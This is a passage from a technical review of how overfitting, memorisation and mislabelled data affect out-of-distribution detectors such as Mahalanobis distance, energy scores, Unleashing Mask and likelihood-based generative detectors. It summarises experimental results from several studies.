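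In another simulation, with 2,000 dimensions and 1,000 training points in each of two classes, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of about 50%, which is no better than chance. This setting is close to the worst case for the score, because it estimates the shared covariance matrix from only as many points as dimensions. The local outlier factor, which compares how densely training points surround an input with how densely they surround its neighbours, stayed above 80%. With 10,000 points per class, the Mahalanobis score nearly matched it.

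Maciejewski and colleagues then examined a real ResNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10. The second column below gives a t-statistic, averaged over the classes, comparing training and test images by their distance from the class mean. Standardised Euclidean distance corrects for each feature's variance but ignores correlations between features.

| Distance | Training–test difference | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, SVHN |
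|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 8.9 | 87.4% | 93.0% |
| Standardised Euclidean | 8.7 | 86.3% | 86.6% |
| Mahalanobis, shared covariance | 8.8 | 78.2% | 91.1% |
| Mahalanobis, one covariance per class | 40.1 | 85.9% | 89.3% |

The Euclidean distance is the most informative about the network itself. It depends only on the class means, which 5,000 images are enough to estimate accurately, so estimation error can't account for a difference of 8.9. The network evidently places new images further from the class means than it places training images. The difference is modest, at roughly 0.3 standard deviations. Some of it comes from misclassified test images, which lie far from their own class mean but perhaps close to another, where a detector might accept them.

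Fitting a separate covariance matrix for each class raises the statistic to 40.1, and most of the increase is probably estimation error. Sharing one matrix across classes removes the increase, but the shared matrix was the worst of the four at detecting CIFAR-100 images. A smaller difference between training and test distances therefore doesn't guarantee better OOD detection.

### Setting the threshold on held-out images

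The false-alarm rate is easy to correct. An engineer can keep some ID images out of training, score them, and set the threshold to reject 5% of them. The detector will then reject about 5% of future ID inputs, provided they come from the same distribution as the held-out images. This works whether the gap came from overfitting or from estimation error. With 1,000 held-out images, the false-alarm rate has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points.

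Moving the threshold cannot restore lost separation. Take the 100-dimensional example again, and suppose OOD activations have a standard deviation of 1.3:

| Standard deviation of new ID activations | Source of threshold | ID rejected | OOD rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no gap) | Training images | 5% | 98% |
| 1.2 | Training images | 83% | 98% |
| 1.2 | Held-out images | 5% | 32% |

The new threshold brings false alarms back to 5%, but the detector now misses two-thirds of the outliers, because the ID images have spread into the region where the outliers lie. If overfitting had also moved the outliers outward by a factor of 1.2, to a standard deviation of 1.56, the detector with the new threshold would catch 98% of them again. The engineer needs OOD images as well as held-out ID images to tell these two cases apart.

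An engineer could also estimate the class means and covariance matrix from held-out ID images, so that they describe images the network had not fitted. But with 5,000 held-out images in 2,000 dimensions, the estimation error would return, with its factor of about 1.67, and choosing the threshold would require another set of images. Holding out that many images also leaves fewer for training, which may increase overfitting.

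### Relative distances and normalised features

A different approach changes the distance. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, fit one extra Gaussian to all the training activations regardless of class, and subtract the distance to it:

$$\text{RMD}_k(z) = \text{MD}_k(z) - \text{MD}_0(z)$$

Here $\text{MD}_k$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance to class $k$ and $\text{MD}_0$ is the distance to the extra Gaussian. In directions where the classes do not differ, the two Gaussians are nearly the same, so their contributions cancel. An input that is unusual only in those directions no longer gets a large score.

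Their experiments include one of the few measurements of how a distance-based detector performs as a network overfits. A convolutional network learned to identify ten classes of bacteria from short stretches of DNA, and the OOD inputs came from 60 other classes. After 50,000 steps, training accuracy was 88.6%, test accuracy was 82.2%, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 66.2%. After 500,000 steps, training and test accuracy had risen to 99.96% and 85.7%, but the AUROC had fallen to 53.1%, barely better than chance. The AUROC of the relative Mahalanobis distance rose with accuracy, then levelled off, and was 69.0% at the end of training.

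The train–test activation gap is a plausible cause of the Mahalanobis score's failure, because the gap between training and test accuracy more than doubled over the same period. Ren and colleagues instead attribute the failure to the many directions that do not distinguish ID from OOD inputs and obscure those that do. On CIFAR-100, they found that OOD images differed from ID test images mainly in the 120 directions of largest variance. The later success of the relative distance shows that the DNA network's activations still separated ID from OOD inputs at least as well as before, but the ordinary distance had stopped making good use of them.

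These explanations are compatible. If new ID and OOD inputs both spread further than training inputs in the uninformative directions, the extra spread adds noise to both sets of scores, and subtracting $\text{MD}_0$ removes much of it. The subtraction should help less in the directions that separate the classes. Neural collapse makes the class Gaussian narrow in those directions, while the overall Gaussian is wide, so the two distances do not cancel. Ren and colleagues did not compare distances for training and held-out inputs, a comparison that would have shown how much the gap contributed.

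*Mahalanobis++* (2025) finds that the lengths of activation vectors vary strongly within and between classes, which violates the assumption of Gaussian clusters with a common covariance and makes detection worse. It therefore normalises every vector to length 1 before fitting the means and covariance, and does the same to each new input. If an overfitted network gives training images longer activation vectors than new images, normalising removes that part of the gap, but not any part that arises because the vectors of new images point in more varied directions.

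No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how much of a detector's error comes from the difference between training and new ID activations. A simple way to measure this would be to fit the detector twice at each checkpoint, once to training images and once to an equal number of held-out images, and test both versions on the same new ID and OOD inputs. Estimation error would affect both fits similarly, so any consistent difference between them would be due to the network having trained on only one of the two sets.

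## Memorised atypical and mislabelled examples

The difference between training and new activations is an average over all training images, but a network memorises some images far more than others. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Unleashing Mask*, make the most direct claim that memorisation harms detection. They argue that fitting atypical images late in training makes a network more confident about unfamiliar ones, and that making it forget those images restores some of its ability to detect outliers. (This is a different group from the Zhu and colleagues who studied failure prediction.)

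### A better detector at epoch 60

Zhu and colleagues trained a 101-layer DenseNet on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs and measured energy-based OOD detection during training. On three OOD datasets, FPR95 was lowest at around epoch 60 and then rose until the end of training. Resetting the threshold would not have helped, because FPR95 already uses a new threshold at each checkpoint. After epoch 60, the network became more confident about both ID and OOD images, and the two sets of scores overlapped more.

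The classifier's test accuracy was still rising and its test loss still falling during this decline. Zhu and colleagues therefore say that the decline is not conventional overfitting, and by the usual definition they are right. Rising test loss can't explain it either. The network may instead have learned something useful for classification but harmful for detection.

The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-100, with a Wide ResNet, and under four learning-rate schedules. In the Henriksson studies, the signs of overfitting appeared when the learning rate suddenly dropped. Two of the four schedules here, cosine and linear, lower the rate smoothly, so the pattern doesn't require a sudden drop. But all four eventually lower the rate, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of a low learning rate from the effect of the images learned at that rate.

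Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2023), whose group also ran the failure-prediction experiments, report the same decline in *Average of Pruning*. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with photographs of scenes as outliers. At first, training and test error fell and AUROC rose. As training error approached zero, test error kept falling, but AUROC began to fall as well. In the last stage, test error was stable while AUROC fluctuated from one checkpoint to the next. In Wide ResNets of several widths, accuracy rose steadily with width, while AUROC rose and then fell.

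### Whether atypical images are responsible

Zhu and colleagues looked at the training images the network still misclassified at epoch 60. Many were atypical, with unclear outlines or cluttered backgrounds, and their scores lay close to the boundary between classes. These were the images the network had left to learn, so the researchers suspected that learning them caused the decline in out-of-distribution detection.

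To test this, they computed the epoch-60 network's loss on each training image and made two small sets, one of high-loss images and one of low-loss images. When each set had 200 CIFAR-10 images, the network correctly classified 3.5% of the high-loss set and 100% of the low-loss set. They then continued training from epoch 60 on one set or the other. They repeated the comparison with three set sizes, two architectures and two datasets, for a total of twelve comparisons.

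In every comparison, FPR95 was lower after training on typical images, by 0.5 to 4.6 points for DenseNet and 3.0 to 14.5 points for the Wide ResNet. AUROC was higher in eleven comparisons and tied in the other.

The result is consistent, but the experiment changes more than how typical the images are. High-loss images have much larger gradients, so training on them changes the weights much more, and perhaps any change of that size would have harmed detection. Training on a few hundred images also differs greatly from the last 40 epochs of ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, the DenseNets tuned on typical images had AUROCs between 83% and 86%, while the energy score reached 92% on the fully trained network. These figures may come from different detectors, but tuning itself seems to have harmed detection, whether the images were typical or atypical.

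Feldman defined memorisation by what happens when an image is left out of training, so high loss at epoch 60 also doesn't establish it. A network may later learn some of these images through patterns they share with others. A better test would be to delete the high-loss images at epoch 60, continue ordinary training on the rest, and compare the result with deleting the same number at random. If the atypical images cause the decline, it should shrink only when the high-loss images are deleted.

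Cheng and colleagues offer an explanation of why such learning might hurt. They suggest that a network with spare capacity picks up weak, noisy features that also occur in other datasets. In their simplified model, one feature is informative only for ID inputs, and $d$ further features carry a weak signal of strength $\eta$ that ID and OOD inputs share. The best classifier of the two ID classes adds them all up:

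$$f(x) = x_1 + \eta \sum_{i=2}^{d+1} x_i$$

With $\eta = 0.01$ and noise of standard deviation 1, increasing the number of shared features from 0 to 50,000 cuts the classification error from 16% to 0.7%. The detector accepts an input if $|f(x)|$ exceeds a fixed threshold. At a threshold of 2, the same increase raises the share of OOD inputs it accepts from 5% to 89%.

Most of that increase comes from holding the threshold fixed. The share of ID inputs accepted also rises, from 16% to 95%, because the shared features raise every score. In this model, the AUROC rises from 63.6% with no shared features to about 67% with 10,000, then falls to 61.3% with 50,000. The model therefore predicts that detection improves and then declines, as it did with width, but the decline is far milder than it appears from the acceptance rates.

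### How Unleashing Mask works

Zhu and colleagues wanted to return a fully trained network to something like its state at epoch 60, using only the training data. Their method estimates how high the training loss would be if the network misclassified its atypical images, then raises the loss to that level.

1. Give every weight a random score. In each layer, set a small share of the weights to zero according to those scores. For CIFAR-10 the method keeps 97.5% of the weights.
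2. Run training images through this damaged copy and record the average loss $t$. For CIFAR-10, $t$ was about 0.10.
3. Go back to the undamaged network and fine-tune it on the training images with the loss

$$L_{\text{UM}} = |L - t| + t$$

where $L$ is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the current batch.

The first step relies on the network's answers for atypical images being easy to change. If its answer for an odd-looking cat depends on a few particular weights, removing some weights at random is likely to change that answer, while its answer for an ordinary cat stays the same. The images that networks got wrong after random removal did tend to look atypical. Removing the smallest weights was much less effective at identifying atypical images than removing random ones.

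In the third step, $t$ is a constant. Training lowers the loss as usual when $L$ is above $t$, but below $t$ the gradient's sign flips and training raises the loss by gradient ascent. A fully trained network might start at $L = 0.001$, where $L_{\text{UM}}$ is 0.199. Training then pushes $L$ up towards 0.10, where $L_{\text{UM}}$ reaches its minimum of 0.10. Ishida and colleagues had proposed a loss of this form in 2020, called flooding, to stop training loss from reaching zero.

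Gradient ascent pushes down the correct class's logit a hundred times harder when that class has probability 0.90 than when it has probability 0.999, so the model first forgets the images whose correct class has the lowest probability. The method does this without identifying any atypical image individually.

The network could reach an average loss of 0.10 without forgetting any images, by lowering its confidence until it gives each correct label a probability of about 0.905. It could also reach that average by forgetting 2% of the images, with a loss of 5 on those and almost none on the rest. Accuracy fell after fine-tuning, so the network probably forgot something, but the results don't show how much of the benefit came from forgetting.

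The pruning variant, called UMAP, does not change the original weights. It uses the same loss to train a second mask that selects which weights to keep. The masked network computes the OOD score and the original network classifies the image, so classification accuracy cannot change. Each input requires a second pass through the network.

### Results and how far they extend

These are the averages for DenseNet with the energy score. UM stands for the version that changes the weights.

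| Trained on | Version | FPR95 | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Original | 42.69% | 92.07% | 94.01% |
| | UM | 33.29% | 93.73% | 92.80% |
| | UMAP | 30.71% | 93.97% | 94.01% |
| CIFAR-100 | Original | 78.46% | 76.29% | 74.86% |
| | UM | 74.05% | 76.22% | 64.55% |
| | UMAP | 72.21% | 75.57% | 74.86% |

On CIFAR-10, UM and UMAP both improve FPR95 and AUROC, and UM lowers accuracy by about a point. On CIFAR-100, FPR95 improves by a few points but AUROC does not improve, and UM lowers accuracy by more than ten points. On ImageNet, with an ordinary pretrained ResNet-50, UM lowers the average FPR95 of the energy score from 57.5% to 47.3%, and UMAP lowers it to 55.0%.

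Outlier exposure, which fine-tunes the network to give uncertain predictions on a separate collection of real outlier images, helped much more. In the same experiments, it reached an FPR95 of 13.8% on CIFAR-10 and 34.7% on CIFAR-100. Adding UM reduced the CIFAR-10 figure to 11.2% and left the CIFAR-100 figure unchanged.

The average for CIFAR-100 combines very different results across outlier datasets. With UM, AUROC rose from 75.8% to 80.7% on photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist, but fell from 75.3% to 66.1% on CIFAR-10 images, which look much more like the training data. The pattern was stronger for the Wide ResNet, whose AUROC on CIFAR-10 images fell from 77.5% to 63.9% with UM and to 60.8% with UMAP. When networks were trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with CIFAR-100 images as outliers, the effects were small and mixed.

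Forgetting therefore seems to improve detection of outliers that differ clearly from the training data, but it can seriously worsen detection of similar ones, possibly because unusual training images help the network learn where a class ends. A network that has forgotten them may still detect that a texture is foreign, but it has less information for distinguishing an unfamiliar vehicle from similar ones in the training data.

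### Rare but legitimate inputs

An atypical training image is still a correct example of its class. If the network forgets the few pedestrians in wheelchairs it trained on, it will probably be less confident about the next one, and a supervisor may reject that input as an outlier.

The usual measures can hide this. Suppose 4% of ID inputs are rare and the network scores all of them below every other ID input. A detector that accepts 95% of ID inputs can then reject every rare one and only about 1% of the rest. Lowering the rare inputs' scores further would not change FPR95, and AUROC could lose at most 4 points, which gains on ordinary inputs might easily offset.

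The loss of accuracy on CIFAR-100 suggests this is a real risk, because Feldman and Zhang had found that some memorised images in that dataset help the network classify particular test images. Zhu and colleagues did not measure false alarms separately for atypical test images. A first test could use the 888 test images that Feldman and Zhang linked to memorised training images. If UM raises the rejection rate for these images much more than the average rate, part of its improvement is offset by rejections of inputs the vehicle should have handled.

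### Wrong labels

Memorising a mislabelled image has no such benefit, because a network can fit it only by associating some peculiarity of that image with the wrong class. Mislabelled images are therefore a cleaner test of whether memorisation itself harms detection.

Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, tested 20 detectors on networks trained with some wrong labels. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 with fine and coarse classes, and Clothing1M, a set of pictures from shopping websites. Each dataset has a clean set of labels and at least one set with real mistakes, in which between 9% and 40% of the labels are wrong. Paid annotators made the mistakes in the CIFAR labels, and the collection process introduced those in Clothing1M. For each set with real mistakes, the researchers made two synthetic sets with the same share of errors, one with the errors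 scattered uniformly and one that matched how often annotators confused each pair of classes.

They trained three architectures on each of the 22 sets of labels, from three starting points, and kept an early and a final checkpoint of each run, for a total of 396 classifiers. All the tests used clean labels and seven OOD datasets. The table gives the AUROC for CIFAR-10 with the best combination of architecture, starting point and checkpoint for each detector, taking the median over OOD datasets:

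| Detector | Clean labels | 9% wrong, human | 40% wrong, human | 40% wrong, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 91.3% | 85.2% | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Energy | 91.3% | 84.9% | 83.0% | 77.4% |
| OpenMax | 90.5% | 86.1% | 80.4% | 77.4% |
| Nearest neighbour | 93.6% | 90.1% | 86.3% | 84.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 96.1% | 87.9% | 86.7% | 89.2% |
| GRAM | 94.5% | 89.5% | 88.6% | 88.0% |

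Every detector in the table got worse, and most of the decline from human labelling errors had already occurred when 9% of labels were wrong. At that level, the median AUROC across all networks and detectors fell by more than 5 points. Detectors that measure distances or feature statistics generally held up best. They depend less on the class the network predicts, which is often wrong when the network was trained on wrong labels. However, GRAM and a multi-layer version of the Mahalanobis score worked well only on the ResNet-18, and were often worse than chance on the other two architectures.

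Much of the decline occurs because wrong labels reduce accuracy, leaving more misclassified ID images. For confidence, the median AUROC on those images was around 50%, which is chance. Only the four detectors that did best overall reached a median of 60%.

Different kinds of labelling error had different effects on detection even when error rates were the same and accuracy was comparable, so accuracy alone does not explain those effects. Uniform errors were usually the most harmful. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues explain that human mistakes are concentrated in certain classes and confusing images, so a network can learn to be unsure about those and confident elsewhere. Uniform errors have no such pattern, and the network's scores for all ID images become low and tightly bunched.

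This means wrong labels can harm a detector even before the network memorises them, by making the network less confident in general. Comparing clean and noisy labels can't separate this effect from that of memorisation. Comparing the two checkpoints helps a little. The early checkpoint was the one with the best accuracy on a validation set with clean labels, before the network had fully fitted the errors. Almost all the detectors performed better with it than with the final checkpoint. We would expect this if memorising errors does harm, but the early checkpoints were chosen for their accuracy, and higher accuracy by itself tends to improve detection.

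Krumpl and colleagues extend their objection about mixed architectures to this study, which also varies the ID dataset. The objection is weaker against the comparison in the table, where every column uses the same images and the same set of architectures.

Wrong labels reduce both accuracy and detection, and correcting them has no drawback except the labour. Rare images with correct labels, however, improve accuracy, and forgetting them helps detect only some outliers. The high-loss images in Zhu's tuning experiment could include both kinds. Checking their labels by hand and repeating the experiment without the mislabelled ones would show how much of the harm comes from correctly labelled images.

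Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also tested whether fitting detectors on clean data helps. The Mahalanobis score performed better when its means and covariance matrix came from the large, noisy training set than when they came from the small, clean validation set. For CIFAR, these sets had 50,000 and 1,000 images respectively, so the estimation error from the small sample apparently outweighed the effect of the wrong labels.

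### Early stopping, dropout and weight decay

If late training harms the detector, the obvious remedy is to stop earlier. Zhu and colleagues compared stopping at the best accuracy with dropout, stronger weight decay and their own method. The FPR95 figures below are for energy on networks trained on CIFAR-10, with each network's accuracy in brackets:

| Version | DenseNet | Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|
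| Final checkpoint | 38.3% (93.7%) | 58.5% (93.9%) |
| Checkpoint with the best accuracy | 37.8% (93.7%) | 67.6% (94.0%) |
| Weight decay 0.01 | 47.6% (92.1%) | 50.2% (93.2%) |
| Weight decay 0.1 | 65.1% (88.5%) | 63.5% (89.9%) |
| Dropout 0.4 | 68.2% (82.6%) | 51.1% (94.2%) |
| UM | 33.7% (92.8%) | 40.4% (92.7%) |
| UMAP | 36.1% (93.7%) | 50.2% (93.9%) |

Stopping training at the best accuracy hardly changed DenseNet's FPR95, because accuracy peaks near the end of training, long after detection performance does. On the Wide ResNet, it made FPR95 nine points worse, although AUROC rose from 87.7% to 88.1%.

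Zhu and colleagues conclude that standard remedies for overfitting bring limited benefits and usually reduce accuracy more. This fits the DenseNet results, where dropout and weight decay made both detection and accuracy worse. On the Wide ResNet, however, dropout of 0.4 improved FPR95 by seven points and slightly raised accuracy, which made it about as good as UMAP. UM performed best on both networks. UMAP improved DenseNet by only two points here, compared with twelve in the main results, so the gain evidently varies considerably between runs.

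Stopping training at epoch 60 would lose the accuracy gained in the last 40 epochs. An engineer can avoid this loss with the arrangement that Geifman and colleagues used for failure prediction, using the final checkpoint to classify the image and the epoch-60 checkpoint to decide whether to accept it. Like UMAP, this takes two network passes per input, but it needs no fine-tuning if someone saved the earlier checkpoint.

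### Choosing a checkpoint without OOD data

Choosing among the checkpoints is much harder than saving them. Zhu and colleagues identified epoch 60 by measuring detection on OOD datasets, which an engineer can't do directly without knowing what outliers the vehicle will meet.

Performance on held-out ID images doesn't show when to stop training either. Test accuracy and test loss were both still improving when detection began to decline, so a stopping rule based on either would have let training continue. When some training labels are wrong, stopping at the best accuracy does help, but only if some correctly labelled images are available to measure it.

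Another option is to set a target for the training loss, which is in effect what Unleashing Mask does. The right target is hard to find. It was about 0.10 for CIFAR-10, 1.20 for CIFAR-100 and 0.6 for ImageNet, so a value chosen for one dataset may be far off for another. The random mask is meant to supply the value automatically, but someone still has to decide how many weights to remove. Zhu and colleagues chose this number using Tiny ImageNet as validation outliers for the CIFAR networks and house numbers for ImageNet. They rightly kept these out of the main tests, and found that keeping anywhere from 96% to 99% of the weights improved detection. The number therefore doesn't have to be exact, at least on CIFAR-10, but they still haven't shown that the method can work without OOD data.

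The choice of validation outliers also matters. Forgetting helped with iNaturalist photographs and hurt with CIFAR-10 images, so the best stopping point for one may be a poor choice for the other. An engineer could instead leave a few classes out of a trial run, treat them as outliers, note when detection peaks, and stop the real run at a similar training loss. This would favour outliers that resemble the training data, which Unleashing Mask handles badly. It would also assume that detection peaks at about the same training loss when all the classes are included.

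Cheng and colleagues try to avoid the choice altogether. They average the network's weights over the later epochs, which makes AUROC much steadier, so it matters less exactly when training stops. Averaging doesn't remove the gradual decline, and for that they use pruning:

1. Train the network and delete the 20% of remaining weights closest to zero.
2. Reset the surviving weights to their values from early in training.
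3. Repeat, for nine rounds of pruning in all, which leaves about 13% of the weights.

On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, pruning raised the AUROC of the confidence score from 91.6% to 92.9%, and adding averaging raised it to 93.3%. With the maximum logit, the two together raised AUROC from 92.6% to 95.5%, and accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. On CIFAR-100, they cut the nearest-neighbour detector's FPR95 from 69.7% to 58.0% with no loss of accuracy. This is a better trade-off between detection and accuracy than UM's on CIFAR-100, but the repeated training takes a lot of compute. The amount of pruning also has to be tuned, because detection gets worse again if too few weights remain.

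The effect of checkpoint choice seems to vary between networks. *GROOD* (2023) reports the standard deviation of AUROC over the last 15 epochs of training on CIFAR-100. For the Mahalanobis score it was 1.05 points on far-OOD data and 0.24 on near-OOD data, and for ODIN it was 0.40 and 0.22. These are much smaller than the differences of 10 or 20 points in the extended Henriksson study, which also mixed architectures and detectors. An engineer can measure this variation with any convenient set of outliers. If it is small, the choice between neighbouring late checkpoints matters little, though a much earlier checkpoint might still have been better.

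Evidence from other kinds of model is also mixed. *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (2022) found that longer fine-tuning hurt detection for almost every combination of text classifier and detector. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that partly trained image generators often match or beat fully trained ones at detection. But *Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025) found that a diffusion model's likelihoods became a better guide to prediction errors on scientific data as training continued, until the improvement levelled off.

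## Generative models and fine-tuned language models

Generative models seem a more natural basis than classifiers for recognising unfamiliar inputs, because they learn what the inputs look like well enough to produce new ones, while a classifier learns only what it needs to tell its classes apart. Language models, unlike most image classifiers, have usually been trained on a very large amount of text before being fine-tuned on the ID data. Long training can make detection worse with both generative models and fine-tuned language models, but overfitting is often not the cause.

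### Detection by likelihood

Many generative models assign a probability density $p_\theta(x)$ to every possible input. Training raises the average log density, or log-likelihood, of the training data. The detector uses the same quantity as its score,

$$S(x) = \log p_\theta(x)$$

on the assumption that OOD inputs have low density.

This assumption can fail even for a perfect model. Suppose each ID input consists of 100 independent Gaussian values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while OOD inputs have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5. Apart from a constant, the true ID log density is $-\frac{1}{2}\sum_i x_i^2$, which averages −50 for ID inputs and −12.5 for OOD inputs. Almost every OOD input then has a higher likelihood than almost every ID input, and the AUROC is close to 0.

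The same reversal happens with images. *OOD Detection with immature Models* repeats a well-known experiment with Glow, a generative model whose reversible steps let it calculate likelihoods exactly. After training on CIFAR-10 photographs, Glow assigned higher likelihoods to simpler images of house numbers. High likelihood on OOD inputs is therefore not evidence of overfitting.

### What memorisation does to likelihood

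A kernel density estimate, a much simpler model, places a small bump of probability on every training point and averages the bumps. In a crowded region, removing one point hardly changes the density. An isolated point gets nearly all its density from its own bump, so the density there collapses if the point is left out. Van den Burg and Williams (2021), in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, looked for the same effect in deep models. They adapted Feldman's definition of memorisation to log densities:

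$$M(i) = \log P(x_i \mid \text{all training data}) - \log P(x_i \mid \text{training data without } x_i)$$

A score of 10 means that including the example multiplied its density by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

They measured this in variational autoencoders (VAEs), which compress an image into a short random code and then rebuild the image from it. For each setting, they trained 100 VAEs, each on nine-tenths of the data, and compared the models trained on a given image with those trained without it.

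One VAE, trained on handwritten digits with a low learning rate, showed no gap between training and test loss. Yet one image had a log density of −178 when left out of training and −97 when included, and −97 is about average for images of that digit. A likelihood detector would treat this image as typical if the model had trained on it and as a far outlier if it had not. With a learning rate ten times higher, a gap appeared, but the highest memorisation scores were already large by then, so stopping training at that point would not have prevented the memorisation.

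The likelihoods also don't show which images a model has memorised. On CelebA, a collection of face photographs, van den Burg and Williams found that more than half of the images with the top 5% of memorisation scores had log densities within the range covering the central 90% of the data.

These experiments did not test OOD detection, so how far each peak extends is unknown. In a kernel density estimate, if an image differs from a memorised digit by one bump width in each of its 784 pixels, that bump's log density at the image is 392 below its peak. Such a narrow peak would raise the likelihood of near-copies but not of most outliers. If VAEs behave similarly, memorisation is more likely to cause false alarms on rare ID inputs than to make the detector accept outliers.

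Van den Burg and Williams suggest adding a broad, low-probability component to the model to absorb atypical images. This should make an image's likelihood depend less on whether the model trained on it, but a detector would then reject rare, legitimate images more consistently.

### Detection by reconstruction error

An ordinary autoencoder also compresses and rebuilds its input, and a detector can use the error directly:

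$$S(x) = -\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt input. The hope is that a network trained to rebuild faces will rebuild an X-ray badly.

Too much flexibility can make detection by reconstruction error fail in two opposite ways. In one, the code has as many numbers as the image, so the network can learn to copy whatever it receives. The error is then zero for both faces and X-rays, and the AUROC is 0.5. This isn't overfitting in the textbook sense, because the network reconstructs new faces perfectly.

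A network that has memorised its training set, like the lookup table described earlier, could instead return the training image closest to its input. Its error would be zero on every training image, and on any other image the error would be the distance to the nearest training image. This would separate new faces from outliers only if outliers were further from the training images than new faces were, and pixel distance is an unreliable way to tell the two apart. A plain grey picture may be closer in pixel distance to some training face than a new face with unusual lighting is.

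Error on held-out ID images distinguishes a copying network, where it is low, from a memorising one, where it is high. VAEs are partly protected against copying because their training loss penalises codes that carry a lot of information about the input.

### Partly trained image generators

The main detector in *OOD Detection with immature Models* uses neither likelihood nor reconstruction error. It measures how strongly an input would change the model if training continued on that input. For each layer $l$ with weights $\theta_l$, it computes

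$$S_l(x) = \log \left\| \nabla_{\theta_l} \log p_\theta(x) \right\|^2$$

An ID input should produce a small gradient, because training has already adjusted the weights to similar inputs. The detector fits a normal distribution to each layer's values on ID images kept out of training, and combines the layers into

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_l \left[ \frac{(S_l(x)-\mu_l)^2}{\sigma_l^2} + \log\left(2\pi\sigma_l^2\right) \right]$$

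A high value indicates an OOD input. Unusually small gradients count against an input as much as unusually large ones.

For each of nine datasets, the experiments compared a Glow model trained on it for 250 epochs with an earlier checkpoint. These are some of the AUROCs for single images. ImageNet32 contains ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 pixels, and KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters.

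| ID data | Earlier checkpoint | OOD data | AUROC, earlier | AUROC, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Epoch 10 | CIFAR-10 | 97.7% | 92.4% |
| | | ImageNet32 | 98.3% | 90.9% |
| KMNIST | Epoch 30 | Pictures of clothing | 73.2% | 67.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Epoch 100 | SVHN | 86.5% | 81.9% |
| | | CelebA | 54.1% | 41.4% |
| | | ImageNet32 | 58.9% | 70.0% |
| ImageNet32 | Epoch 40 | SVHN | 89.5% | 99.9% |

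On many other pairs the two models performed practically equally. The comparison somewhat favours partial training, because the earlier checkpoint was chosen from ten candidates and the choice varied with the ID dataset. The declines on SVHN are probably too large for this selection to explain.

The paper links the decline to ID data being simpler than the OOD data. It reports that with complex ID data, the scores of ID and OOD images keep moving apart, although a good AUROC needs only a modest separation. The SVHN and ImageNet32 rows fit this explanation, but the CIFAR-10 rows don't. Detection of house numbers got worse even though CIFAR-10 photographs are more complex than house numbers. The only improvement was on ImageNet32, which is at least as varied as CIFAR-10.

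Likelihood also became worse at separating outliers from ID data in the one dataset pair for which the paper gives figures. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and traffic signs as the outliers, its AUROC fell from 63.1% at epoch 50 to 55.0% at the end of training.

This could happen without overfitting. When ID and OOD inputs overlap, the best possible score is the ratio of their densities, $p_{\text{ID}}(x)/p_{\text{OOD}}(x)$, so a model that learns $p_{\text{ID}}$ more accurately may move further from the best detector. Unlike overfitting, this failure could get worse as the model generalises better. Comparing likelihoods on training images and held-out ID images at epochs 10 and 250 would show whether the SVHN model had also overfitted.

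### Detection after fine-tuning a language model

Developers usually adapt a pre-trained language model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on a smaller dataset. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, tested how fine-tuning affects OOD detection. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 model that turns text into vectors, for ten epochs. The distance-based detectors used the model's hidden states, the language-model equivalent of penultimate activations.

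This table shows two of their comparisons with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. In the first, the model sorts newsgroup posts by topic, and the outliers are sentence pairs from a reasoning test. In the second, it labels long film reviews as positive or negative, and the outliers are short passages from other film reviews.

| ID data | Measure | Pre-trained | Epoch 1 | Epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
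| Newsgroup posts | Classification accuracy | 5.3% | 79.1% | 85.8% |
| | AUROC, Mahalanobis | 100.0% | 96.1% | 94.5% |
| | AUROC, nearest neighbour | 100.0% | 93.4% | 92.2% |
| | AUROC, confidence | – | 75.7% | 83.3% |
| Film reviews | Classification accuracy | 50.0% | 93.8% | 93.9% |
| | AUROC, Mahalanobis | 99.6% | 95.1% | 89.3% |
| | AUROC, nearest neighbour | 96.7% | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| | AUROC, confidence | – | 69.9% | 78.1% |

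Fine-tuning made the distance-based detectors worse and the confidence-based detector better, although the confidence-based detector was still weaker afterward. Uppaal and colleagues attribute the decline to how the model arranges text. Before fine-tuning, each source of text forms its own cluster. Fine-tuning splits the in-distribution cluster into one cluster per class, and unfamiliar text ends up between them.

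Most of the decline on newsgroup posts can't be overfitting, because it happened in the first epoch, while the model was still learning the task. Overfitting is a more plausible explanation for the decline on film reviews. Between epochs 1 and 10, accuracy barely changed, but the Mahalanobis score's FPR95 rose from 25.4% to 61.8%. A widening gap between activations on training text and on new text could cause this, but the model could also have specialised further in telling positive from negative reviews, discarding other information that distinguishes kinds of text.

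The results also suggest that tighter clusters are not enough for good detection. On newsgroup posts, the average angle between an embedding and its class mean shrank from 24.3° to 14.3° between epochs 1 and 10, while both distance-based detectors got slightly worse.

The effect reversed when the outliers came from the same source as the ID data. Uppaal and colleagues divided a collection of news articles by topic and treated some topics as OOD. The pre-trained model put all the articles in the same region, and its Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of only 55.0%. Fine-tuning raised this to 87.7% and the nearest-neighbour AUROC from 81.6% to 92.5%.

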